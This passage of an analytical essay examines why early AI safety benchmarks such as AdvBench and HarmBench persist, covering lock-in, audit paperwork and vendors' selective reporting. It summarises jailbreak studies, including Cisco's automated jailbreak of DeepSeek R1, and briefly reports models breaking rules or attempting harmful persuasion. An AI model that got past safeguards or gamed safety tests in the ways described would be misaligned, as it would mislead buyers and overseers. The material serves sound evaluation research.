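But keyboards were cheap to change in David's account too, and it was training typists that was expensive. Datasets are hard to replace because past results were measured on them. Someone who wants to compare a new attack with an old one on a new dataset has to run the old attack again. According to Beyer and colleagues, Zou and colleagues' attack, GCG, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt with its default settings, or about 133 million for a set as large as AdvBench. A company that only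 sends plain prompts needs much less compute, since it needs one answer per prompt.

The old results are also less comparable than they look. Beyer and colleagues found that papers often use only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and don't always explain how they chose them. Papers also use different judges. When the team gave more than five million answers to two common judges, attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks. Researchers who want a fair comparison often have to rerun the earlier methods anyway, and they could do that on a new dataset at roughly the same cost.

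If only 30 of the 100 other laboratories in the worked example use the same prompts and judge, the old dataset is worth 6 + 3 = 9, less than the 10 a laboratory would get by switching alone. Lock-in would then continue only if people overestimated how comparable the scores were, or if readers cared more about a familiar name than about the details of the test.

Unlike a typist choosing a keyboard, a laboratory can also use both datasets and report both scores. Even if the old prompts are now useful only for comparison, the laboratory keeps the 10 it gets from comparison and gains the 10 that the new dataset is worth in itself. The total of 20 beats the 16 it has now if the extra run costs less than 4, and for plain prompts the cost should be small. The need for comparison can therefore explain why a report keeps an old score, but it is a much weaker explanation for a report that contains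 nothing newer.

### What lock-in predicts about displacement

If comparison with past results keeps the old datasets in use, better prompts and critical papers alone will not displace them. Users will wait for one another to switch, and then many will switch within a short time. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, railway companies were reluctant to change the width of their tracks unless neighbouring lines did so too.

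*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways users can arrive at compatible products. They can make separate choices that happen to converge, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters or several products at once. In AI safety, the leader might be a large model catalogue and the standards body a consortium such as MLCommons. The closest thing to a converter would be a table of older models' and attacks' scores on a new dataset. The lock-in account predicts that a new dataset published with such a table will spread faster than an equally good one without it.

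If this explanation is right, the users who least need outside results should be the first to stop using the old datasets. A developer that compares its new model only with its own previous one can switch tests freely, as long as it still has the old model to run on the new test. This fits the system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely largely on material other than the old datasets. Researchers who study attacks should be among the last to switch, because they need to compare their work with so many earlier papers. The explanation would be less plausible if users dropped the old datasets one at a time, with no leader or agreement, or if the datasets lasted longest among publishers that score every model themselves.

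## Second explanation: buyers and auditors need evidence they can file

Some people who ask for a safety test never compare its result with anything. A purchasing manager or an auditor may only need a document showing that somebody tested the system. According to the second explanation, the early datasets persist because they provide that document cheaply, and the people who handle it rarely have to ask whether the test was any good. The idea comes from research on schools, hospitals and audits that long predates language models.

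### Procedures that make an organisation look responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many formal procedures that barely affect their daily work. They thought organisations adopt procedures not only to coordinate complicated work, which was the usual explanation, but also because courts, professions and the public regard them as proper. They called these beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking the results. An organisation that follows the procedures gains trust and money whether or not they work, and using an accepted technique "avoids claims of negligence".

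One of their examples is the economic forecast. A company may commission an econometric analysis that nobody reads or believes, because investors are more willing to trust a plan that comes with one. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they acted prudently. A safety report could protect a company in the same way after its chatbot gives someone dangerous advice.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations keep their procedures separate from their real work, which they call decoupling, because close checks on results would expose the gap between the two. Hospitals, in their account, record that they treated patients and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept its results at face value. An AI company would be decoupling its safety tests from its release decisions if its compliance team filed a benchmark score while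 its engineers relied on other evidence to decide whether to release the model.

The theory applies best to things whose quality is hard to see. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers can inspect a car, but nobody can discredit a high school graduate so easily. An AI system falls between the two, because a buyer can try it out but serious failures may be too rare to show up. A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of giving none in a trial of 100 conversations.

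Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations are effective overall, but they think the good faith that ceremony creates may sometimes be the best way to get people to work well.

### Why organisations copy each other's procedures

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy their competitors, especially when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members take the same ideas from one employer to the next.

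*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of the cases behind the theory. WNET, a public television station in New York, had lost much of its government funding and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Consultants proposed a more top-down structure, which made the station look like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell thought consulting firms in general spread "a few organizational models throughout the land".

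All three pressures could affect safety testing. A large customer can insist on a test, a company that doesn't know which test to run can copy a rival, and security staff can bring a familiar questionnaire to a new job. Uncertainty encourages copying, and even an expert would struggle to choose among the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed. But the theory predicts only that companies will choose similar tests, not that the tests will be bad.

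### Why audits favour some kinds of evidence

Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) examines how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and environmental protection. According to the London School of Economics, where Power is a professor of accounting, governments had moved from direct control towards checking organisations' own controls. Organisations then introduced numerical measures, partly to make themselves "auditable". Power argues that the demands on audits are poorly matched to what audits can do.

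An auditor who can't judge a model can still check that its developer follows a written procedure. Developers who expect this check have a reason to prefer tests that leave a tidy record. With a fixed set of prompts, they can file a percentage with a date and a version number. An expert who spends weeks looking for weaknesses may learn more, but the findings are harder to summarise and nobody can repeat the work exactly. Audits could therefore favour fixed prompt sets such as AdvBench even if the auditors don't know them.

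In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of his thesis with a later model of how audit trails shape what organisations do. Audit trails are the records that organisations keep so that others can check them.

### How a test's quality drops out of view

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a chatbot for its patients, but nobody there knows how to test one. To save time, the hospital asks the vendor for evidence of safety using a questionnaire that other buyers already use. The vendor chooses a test, runs it and answers "yes" to the question about testing. An auditor later confirms that the vendor has a testing policy and a report that matches it, and the hospital files the answers.

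When the vendor reduces the report to a "yes", the answer doesn't show how good the test was. One vendor might spend an afternoon sending AdvBench's 520 plain prompts to the underlying model, while another might pay specialists to attack the finished chatbot for six weeks. Both can truthfully say they tested for safety. The hospital would have to read the reports to see the difference, but it asked for a document because it couldn't judge the technical details.

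A real template of this kind is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" CSA's *Listings for Critical AI*, an entry in its public registry of vendors, describes the questionnaire as a set of yes/no questions for customers and auditors. Vendors can fill it in without outside help and, according to CSA's *Filling in the AI-CAIQ* (2025), submit this self-assessment to obtain Level 1 of the "STAR for AI" scheme.

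But besides tick boxes, the form has a section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence, so a careful buyer could find out which dataset a vendor used. Whether the quality of the test affects the sale therefore depends on who reads that section.

### What the requirements ask for

The questionnaire follows CSA's AI Controls Matrix, a list of policies, procedures and technical measures for AI companies. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), companies are supposed to decide which systems to cover, select and implement the controls that apply, and then use the questionnaire to check compliance.

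The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to determine whether technical audits such as red teaming are "formalized and documented", and to confirm that each model in their sample "underwent adversarial testing" before release. The controls on audits, secure development, security testing and the screening of inputs and outputs name no dataset. Their closest reference is to "LLM benchmarking", given as an example of AI-specific security testing. A score from HarmBench or almost any other benchmark would fit that description.

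CSA does ask about the quality of a test in places. Auditors should check that red teaming covers "rapidly evolving attack techniques", including attacks in several languages, attacks that use images or sound, and manipulation of the small units of text that models process. An auditor who applied this strictly would reject a report based only on AdvBench's plain prompts, which contain no attack technique. CSA also expects auditors to use professional judgement and keep up with current practice. But the guidelines don't set a minimum difficulty or a pass mark for these attacks, so whether a weak test is rejected depends largely on the auditor's knowledge.

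Other organisations use similarly open wording, and none of the passages described here names a dataset. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has drafted a requirement for security assessments, "e.g., AI red teaming, penetration testing", before a company deploys a new model and at least once a year afterwards. *Quality Control and Red Teaming*, a control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls for a "formal program" of evaluation and adversarial testing before a system goes into production. The website myctrl.tools, which reproduces security frameworks, carries advice from the US standards agency NIST to track security tests and metrics. One suggested metric is "red-teaming activities", which a company could satisfy by counting exercises.

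The matrix incorporates elements of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). ISO published the standard in December 2023, two months before HarmBench came out, so it can't be the reason companies use HarmBench. A certificate under the standard also covers how an organisation manages its AI, not how often a particular model gives harmful answers.

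The Singapore government uses the same kind of form in its AI Verify framework. It asks companies to mark each process check "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and to support the answer with evidence. For a check on labelling AI-generated content, a company needs "documentary evidence" of its labels or disclaimers. AI Verify is a testing framework, not a procurement clause. If a government department required a particular dataset in a contract, that would be much stronger evidence for the second explanation than any of the wording above.

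### What it means that the wording names no early dataset

The wording of the standards and audit questions does not support a strong version of the second explanation, in which auditors and standards bodies force companies to keep using the early datasets. A company could replace AdvBench with a better test and still answer "yes" to every question about adversarial testing. Singapore's Starter Kit does recommend particular benchmarks, but its core list leaves out the early datasets.

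A weaker version of this explanation fits better. Because the requirements are vague, they create demand for some test but little demand for a good one. This explains why a weak test can survive, but not why companies would choose HarmBench over a newer public dataset that is just as easy to run. Explaining that choice requires another factor, such as a tool that already includes HarmBench, a name that buyers recognise or a vendor's wish for a good score.

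There is some evidence that buyers want scores for their files. Microsoft, for instance, aims its HarmBench-based ranking partly at compliance teams, though this doesn't show how its customers use the ranking. Researchers could get better evidence by counting how many of the vendor questionnaires in CSA's registry cite an early dataset to support their answers. If hardly any do, filing requirements probably have little to do with the datasets' survival.

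### From the OWASP Top 10 to its list for language models

A document written for another purpose can become a requirement. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, first published its Top 10 in 2003 to make web developers aware of common weaknesses. The payment card industry later cited OWASP's guidance in its security standard as an example of good practice for writing secure software. Companies that handle card payments have to meet that standard, so auditors could ask them about what had been educational material.

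Some audit guidance now uses OWASP's newer list for language models. The Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells companies to incorporate guidance from the list into their audit policies. CSA's auditing guidelines also tell auditors to check that red teams pay particular attention to two weaknesses from the list: "insecure output handling", where software trusts a model's output without checking it, and "excessive agency", where a model has more power to act than it needs. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security*, part of the company's security benchmark for cloud services, only recommends the list as a "highly relevant" resource for understanding threats.

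CSA's wording also shows how an old version can stay in use. OWASP used the name "insecure output handling" in 2023 and changed it to "improper output handling" in its 2025 edition, but CSA was still using the old name in June 2026. The old name hardly matters in practice, since an auditor would look for much the same weakness, but an outdated set of test prompts would be a bigger problem.

OWASP's list also differs from safety datasets in that it names kinds of weakness and leaves testers to decide how to look for them. A developer can't pass by training a model to recognise the ten headings, as it could with 520 fixed prompts. For auditors who rely on a familiar document, a list of risks should therefore stay useful longer than a fixed set of prompts.

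### Whether revising the standards solves the problem

Standards bodies do update their texts, and CSA does so fairly quickly. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.0.2* (2025) came out on 16 October 2025, and version 1.1 followed just over eight months later, on 23 June 2026. ISO is slower and reviews each standard at least every five years. By comparison, Anthropic published system cards in June and September 2026. At that pace, a developer would release two or three models between CSA's two versions and about 20 between ISO reviews held five years apart.

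The gap matters less than it seems, because a requirement that names no dataset doesn't go out of date when a dataset does. "Adversarial testing" can refer to this year's methods as well as those from 2023. For the same reason, a vendor can answer a revised questionnaire with the same kind of report it used for the old one, unless the revision adds something about the quality of the test.

More frequent assessments could make the old datasets more attractive. HITRUST's draft calls for an assessment before every new model. A company that released four models a year and commissioned a six-week red-team exercise for each would spend 24 weeks a year on red-teaming. If the auditor accepted either method, the company could save months by running a fixed set of prompts instead, which would take a few days a year at most.

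### What this account predicts about displacement

The sociologists Schneiberg and Clemens warn that the same evidence can fit institutional and economic explanations equally well. A company that files a familiar score to avoid blame may be following custom, or it may have calculated that filing the score is the cheapest legal protection.

The filing and lock-in explanations lead to different predictions. People who need to compare results care about the score and the method behind it, while people who need a document to file care mostly that it exists and that others will accept it. If filing keeps the old datasets in use, publishing older models' scores on a new dataset will do little to increase its use. Approval from a standards body or a large customer will help much more, even if the new test is no more informative than the old one.

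If this explanation is right, the old datasets should disappear when someone with the power to reject them as evidence does so, perhaps a regulator or an insurer. Meyer and Rowan note that organisations without the expected procedures can face higher insurance premiums and legal liability. The change should come suddenly and at different times in different industries, as each industry's auditors start asking for something new. Research papers that criticise the datasets should have little effect until someone turns the criticism into a question on a form that buyers or auditors use.

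Researchers could also test this explanation directly. Meyer and Rowan suggested an experiment to see whether banks would lend more to companies whose plans came with econometric projections. In a similar experiment for AI, researchers could give purchasing managers two files on the same chatbot, one with a HarmBench score and one with the result of a harder but unfamiliar test. It would support the explanation if the managers preferred the HarmBench file and didn't ask how either test worked, and count against it if they asked about the attacks and the judge.

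## Third explanation: sellers prefer tests they can pass

Vendors who have to show buyers evidence of safety can often choose the test. The third explanation is that the early datasets persist because vendors pick tests that make their products look good, and an old, easy test does this more reliably than a new, hard one. The argument begins with an economic theory about used cars.

### Markets where buyers can't see quality

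Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know how good a product is and buyers don't. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gives a simple example. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. At that price only the owners of lemons will sell. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and nobody sells a good car.

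In Akerlof's own model, cars come in every quality and the whole market can collapse. Owners value a car at its quality, x, which ranges evenly from 0 to 2, while buyers value it at 1.5x. At a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth

1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is always less than the price. No cars change hands, although buyers value every car more than its owner does.

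A company buying a chatbot may be in a similar position, since it can't easily tell a carefully trained model from a carelessly trained one. Akerlof points out that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, because buyers judge all sellers by their average quality, and one careful seller only raises that average. A developer would then have little commercial reason to pay for better safety work, or for a test that could reveal it.

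The theory assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for computer security, suggesting that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. The same could be true of AI. A vendor that has only run AdvBench's plain prompts may sincerely believe that its product is safe. The buyer still gets a good score from an easy test, even though the vendor has hidden nothing.

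### Who chooses the examiner

The usual remedy is independent evaluation, but Anderson argues that it can fail if the seller pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computer systems, the government tested products it meant to use itself. The later European scheme, ITSEC, made vendors pay for their own evaluations, and its international successor, the Common Criteria, kept this rule. This gave vendors a reason to look for the evaluator who would give them "the easiest ride", perhaps by asking fewer questions. Evaluators could in theory lose their licences for poor work. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them, though disputed cases are likely to be worse than average.

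AI vendors have even more freedom. The early datasets cost nothing to use, so a vendor can run several of them privately, without hiring an evaluator, and then choose which results to show.

### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose a weak product has a 20% chance of a good score on any one test, and its vendor tries ten independent tests. The chance that the product does badly on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The vendor therefore has about an 89% chance of getting at least one good score that it can truthfully advertise.

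A buyer learns much less from a good score when the vendor chooses which result to advertise. Suppose that half the products on the market are weak, and that a strong product has an 80% chance of a good score on each test. If the buyer picks one test and the product does well, the chance that it is weak falls from 50% to 20%. If the vendor runs all ten tests and advertises a good result, the chance falls only to about 47%.

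The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If they all measured the same thing, a product that failed one would fail the rest, and the vendor's chance of a good score would stay at 20%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 18 models run on three newer tests of AI agents, which are models that can take actions with software tools. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, InjecAgent measures whether it obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, and R-Judge measures whether it can tell safe records of agents' behaviour from unsafe ones.

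The three tests ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because a model that can't finish a harmful task scores well even if it never refuses. With R-Judge scored only on harmless records, 12 of the 18 models ranked in the top five on at least one test. Perfect agreement between the tests would have put only five models there, and unrelated rankings about 11. Most of these models' sellers could therefore have found a flattering result. Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement because the tests measure different behaviour, and they don't regard it as a sign that any test is invalid.

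Vendors can also choose which version of a product to test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, describes developers who publish results only for models with safeguards in place. This makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed the safeguards.

The clearest documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by general ability. People compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little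 bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

It is less clear how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers report with their abilities on other benchmarks, and found no statistically significant evidence that developers trained for particular benchmarks or reported scores strategically. But it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a score on it, so the comparison could easily miss a company that hid a few bad results. It also concerned general ability, which outsiders test extensively in new models.

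### Safetywashing

A developer may not need to search for a flattering test, because scores on some safety tests rise whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

They first used principal component analysis to combine 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. This method finds the weighted combination of test results that varies most across the models, and here that combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% would mean that the capability score and the safety test ranked the models in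 exactly the same order. They treated anything below 40% as low.

| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple-choice version | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions whose text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, questions whose text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| HarmBench with GCG attacks | −28.4% |
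| HarmBench with TAP attacks, in which a model writes the jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety tests, including TruthfulQA, tracked capability closely. For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is 81.5%. A developer could therefore expect a better TruthfulQA score simply from training a larger model. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one motive for safetywashing, especially when the public or regulators are putting pressure on a company. They also criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on BBQ's answerable questions as a safety measure, although BBQ included those questions only for comparison.

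A high correlation doesn't prove that a test measures only capability. More capable models also tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. The sample of 26 models can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that work. Mazeika and Phan, who led the work on HarmBench, also co-wrote the paper, and its results are favorable to their dataset.

Among the early datasets, TruthfulQA fits the incentive explanation well, but HarmBench with jailbreaks doesn't, because more capable models tended to do slightly worse on it. Ren and colleagues didn't report a correlation for HarmBench's plain prompts, which Microsoft and Stanford use in their main rankings.

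### Selling tests and protection

Companies that sell safety testing can take the same shortcut. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (February 2026) reported that many buyers struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP had written *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to help buyers tell meaningful testing from superficial "jailbreak-only" services.

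The guide warns against vendors that pass off a stock library of jailbreaks as their own work. According to Help Net Security, its other warning signs are vague promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and scores that don't explain how the vendor rates severity or how anyone could reproduce the result. Good signs include custom tests that find something new and human review of the most serious findings. The guide appears to treat repackaged tests as a real problem, but it doesn't estimate how many vendors sell them.

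A company that sells protection can benefit more from a failing score than from a passing one. Cisco, whose products include an AI security service called AI Defense, tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon after the model's release made headlines worldwide. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought the year before, randomly selected 50 of HarmBench's 400 text prompts and ran an automated jailbreaking method on each. R1 complied with all 50. The assessment cost less than $50 and used a method similar to one in AI Defense. Cisco published the result on 31 January 2025 and concluded that companies needed "third-party guardrails", which security firms sell. Fortune (2025) was among the outlets that covered the result.

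Cisco contrasted R1 with other leading models that had shown "at least partial resistance". Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives much lower attack success rates for two of them, 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Futurism noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time. On 50 prompts that is 48 failures, only two fewer than R1, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be chance. Cisco had a commercial interest in the result, but its evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak was strong.

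HarmBench can therefore help two kinds of seller. A developer can send the plain prompts and report that its model refused nearly all of them, while a security firm can add attacks and report that the same model failed. Both benefit from a name that buyers recognise, which may be one reason HarmBench has a stronger commercial position than the other early datasets.

Another seller, Enkrypt AI, criticised the tests themselves. In *Why LLM Safety Leaderboards Matter* (July 2025), it objected that Microsoft's Foundry leaderboard was based on HarmBench, since developers can tune their models to fixed public datasets and inflate the scores over time. It also pointed out that Microsoft used only direct prompts, treated mild and severe failures alike, and gave no confidence intervals, so small differences in rank might be noise. Enkrypt AI then presented its own leaderboard as a better solution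 and invited readers to book a product demonstration.

Most of Enkrypt AI's criticism of Microsoft's leaderboard is fair. But it also says the leaderboard misses weapons and criminal planning, although HarmBench has categories for chemical weapons and illegal activities, according to SecurityWeek's report on the Cisco test. Enkrypt AI stresses the range of subjects and the links to official frameworks when describing its own leaderboard. It doesn't mention confidence intervals or fresh prompts, two of the things it found missing from Microsoft's.

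### Whether the market punishes weak claims

Akerlof did not think such markets always collapse. Sellers can offer guarantees, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again. Licences and diplomas certify the quality of skilled workers. In AI, well-informed buyers could ask for harder tests, and rivals could expose a misleading score.

Economists have a stronger version of this reply, which Autor (2004) calls the full-disclosure principle in *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*. Suppose ten developers would each get a different score from 1 to 10 on a hard test that everyone trusts, and that publishing a score costs nothing. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the developers with 6 or more gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent ones average 3, which gives those with 4 and 5 a reason to publish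 too. This continues until only the worst developer is silent, and buyers can infer its score. Buyers would therefore infer that a developer quoting only an easy test had done badly on the hard one.

Buyers can treat a seller's silence as proof of a bad result only if the test is cheap, trusted and familiar to them. Autor illustrates the effect of expensive verification with paintings that buyers value at 50% more than their owners do. If an appraisal costs $5,000, nobody appraises a painting worth less than $10,000 to its owner. Similarly, a small AI vendor might skip a long red-team exercise because of the price, so its silence wouldn't prove that it had a bad result.

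*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) reviews evidence from other industries and finds that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. For example, makers of healthy food tend to publish nutritional information, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Outside checks can help. Restaurants improved their practices when customers could easily see their hygiene grades.

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people could delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Seeing each system's accuracy, though not the quality of its data, helped participants avoid the poor ones. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it shrank when poor systems dominated the market. But the researchers chose which score to show, and it was accurate. The experiment therefore supports giving buyers a trustworthy score, but it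 didn't test whether buyers would be misled by a score that a seller had picked.

Rivals do sometimes expose problems. Several researchers behind the Chatbot Arena study work for Cohere, whose models compete on that leaderboard. They complained to its organisers in November 2024, and the organisers published a testing policy the next month. Singh and colleagues believe their complaint was part of the reason, but they still saw unequal treatment afterwards.

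Exposure has had less visible effect on safety tests. Microsoft still hadn't changed its datasets nine months after Enkrypt AI's critique. *Security Stress Test*, an outside assessment of a later DeepSeek model, found that the model's safeguards were still easy to defeat. None of these cases shows how many customers a company lost because of a misleading safety score, which would be the most direct evidence that reputation works.

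### How well the incentive explanation fits

The incentive explanation works best for vendors that choose their own tests and show the results to customers. It doesn't explain why Stanford and the Future of Life Institute publish scores from the early datasets, since neither sells the models it grades. Microsoft is an intermediate case because it sells access to the models in its catalogue and might want them all to look safe, but it also needs scores that help customers choose between them.

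Large developers don't fit the explanation neatly either. They have an interest in easy tests, yet Anthropic and OpenAI now rely mostly on other material, and Anthropic has published at least one unflattering result. However, private tests also let a developer be selective, because outsiders can't see the results it leaves out.

If sellers' incentives keep the early datasets in use, a harder test will enter sales material only after some products do well on it. The strongest seller should adopt it first, to embarrass competitors, and the weakest should keep the old scores longest. Publishing older models' results on the new test would do little to speed its adoption. Sellers that expect to fail would lobby against any standard that required it. Security firms, however, would adopt a hard test at once, because high failure rates help them sell protection.

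The old datasets should disappear fastest where buyers choose the test and pay the examiner, as the American government did under the Orange Book. Researchers could check this by comparing vendors' advertised scores with the same products' results on tests chosen in advance. If vendors select which results to advertise, the advertised scores should be consistently better, and the gap should be smaller where the customer picked the test.

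## The case for keeping the old tests

Defenders of the early datasets disagree with the three explanations so far, which treat the datasets' survival as some kind of failure. They argue that an old, easy test can still expose a careless developer, show that an update has made a model worse, and measure change over several years. They also think heavy reuse may damage a test's rankings less than critics expect.

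### Easy tests as a minimum standard

SimpleSafetyTests includes requests as blunt as "Tell me how to make a bomb". If a model answers them, nobody needs a harder test to conclude that it isn't ready for release. Vidgen and colleagues also think a model that fails these prompts is probably vulnerable to subtler ones.

Failing an easy test can be very informative even if passing it isn't. Suppose again that a buyer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being too dangerous to deploy, but that 30% of dangerous systems and only 2% of acceptable ones fail the test. A failure then raises that chance to 79%, while a pass lowers it only to 15%. Some security researchers have defended old network-traffic data from DARPA, the US defence research agency, on similar grounds.

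Some models still fail the old tests. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. Small models do much worse. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested models that can run on devices with little computing power. Two automated judges scored 1,600 answers to SimpleSafetyTests from 16 of these models and agreed that 40% were harmful. That figure doesn't describe typical products, because the study included old models such as GPT-2, which wasn't designed to refuse requests. But companies increasingly use small models commercially, and an easy test can still identify unsafe ones.

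SimpleSafetyTests also gave clearer results than HarmBench for these 16 models. One of the judges, GPT-4o, classed 55% of the HarmBench answers as neither harmful nor safe, compared with 6% for SimpleSafetyTests. HELM Safety gives such answers half marks. When Shaik and colleagues tried other scoring rules, the gap between a model's best and worst rank averaged 7.4 places on HarmBench and less than one on SimpleSafetyTests.

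A minimum standard only works if people report it as one. Kaiyom and colleagues acknowledge that HELM Safety can't show that a model is safe, but their overall score doesn't treat SimpleSafetyTests as a minimum. A model that gave harmful answers to ten of the 100 prompts would lose 0.10 on that test but only 0.02 on the five-test average. It could make up that loss with a higher score on the stereotype test, and a buyer who saw only the average wouldn't know that the model had failed SimpleSafetyTests.

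### Catching regressions after an update

In software, a regression happens when a change breaks something that used to work. Engineers look for regressions by rerunning old tests after every change. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends the same for AI agents, with the team responsible for an incident writing a test for it that stays in the collection permanently.

New versions of a model are not always safer than old ones. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether three successive versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would try to persuade people of harmful things. The May 2025 version often tried to on extreme topics, contrary to Google's policy, while the June version tried much less often. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran nine models and their successors through the same 40 scenarios. Five of the successors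 broke the rules less often than their predecessors, and four broke them more often.

Saturation is an advantage when testing whether an update has made a model less safe. If the model refused all 100 prompts last month, a single harmful answer today stands out. Suppose an update makes the model comply with 2% of such requests. The chance that it complies with at least one of the 100 prompts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

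That calculation assumes that the update affects requests like the ones in the test, but *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) suggests that it may not. In its experiments, Google's Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, but attacks that worked on one generation of Gemma worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer who had kept only the attacks that worked on Gemma 2 could easily have missed Gemma 3's new weaknesses. Old items are therefore worth keeping in a regression test, but the developer also has to add new ones.

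### Measuring change over several years

Scores are comparable over time only if the test stays the same. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) therefore gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The newer models from Mistral and Alibaba did better than their predecessors. Ford and colleagues call fixed benchmarks "a principled way to track these shifts".

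But keeping the prompts fixed isn't enough. The team used 17 human raters for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, so rater differences could explain part of the change. Automated judges have a similar problem. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge 12 differently worded sets of instructions for the same HarmBench answers. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A company that wants to compare this year's score with one from 2024 has to keep the old judge and its exact instructions as well as the old prompts.

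Zhang found that the models' ranking was more stable than their scores. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, averaged 0.89. This means that two sets of instructions typically put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while those in the middle often swapped.

Researchers can measure change by keeping a test fixed or by running a new test on old models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) took the second approach with 72 models and found that newer ones generally committed fewer violations. But old models don't always stay available. Google twice replaced the version of Gemini that researchers studying persuasion were testing, and they had to use a slightly older set of topics to compare all three versions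 exactly.

Some early datasets are also too easy for measuring progress. The best models of 2023 already had perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests, so later models can't score higher. HarmBench leaves more room for improvement, at least for some developers.

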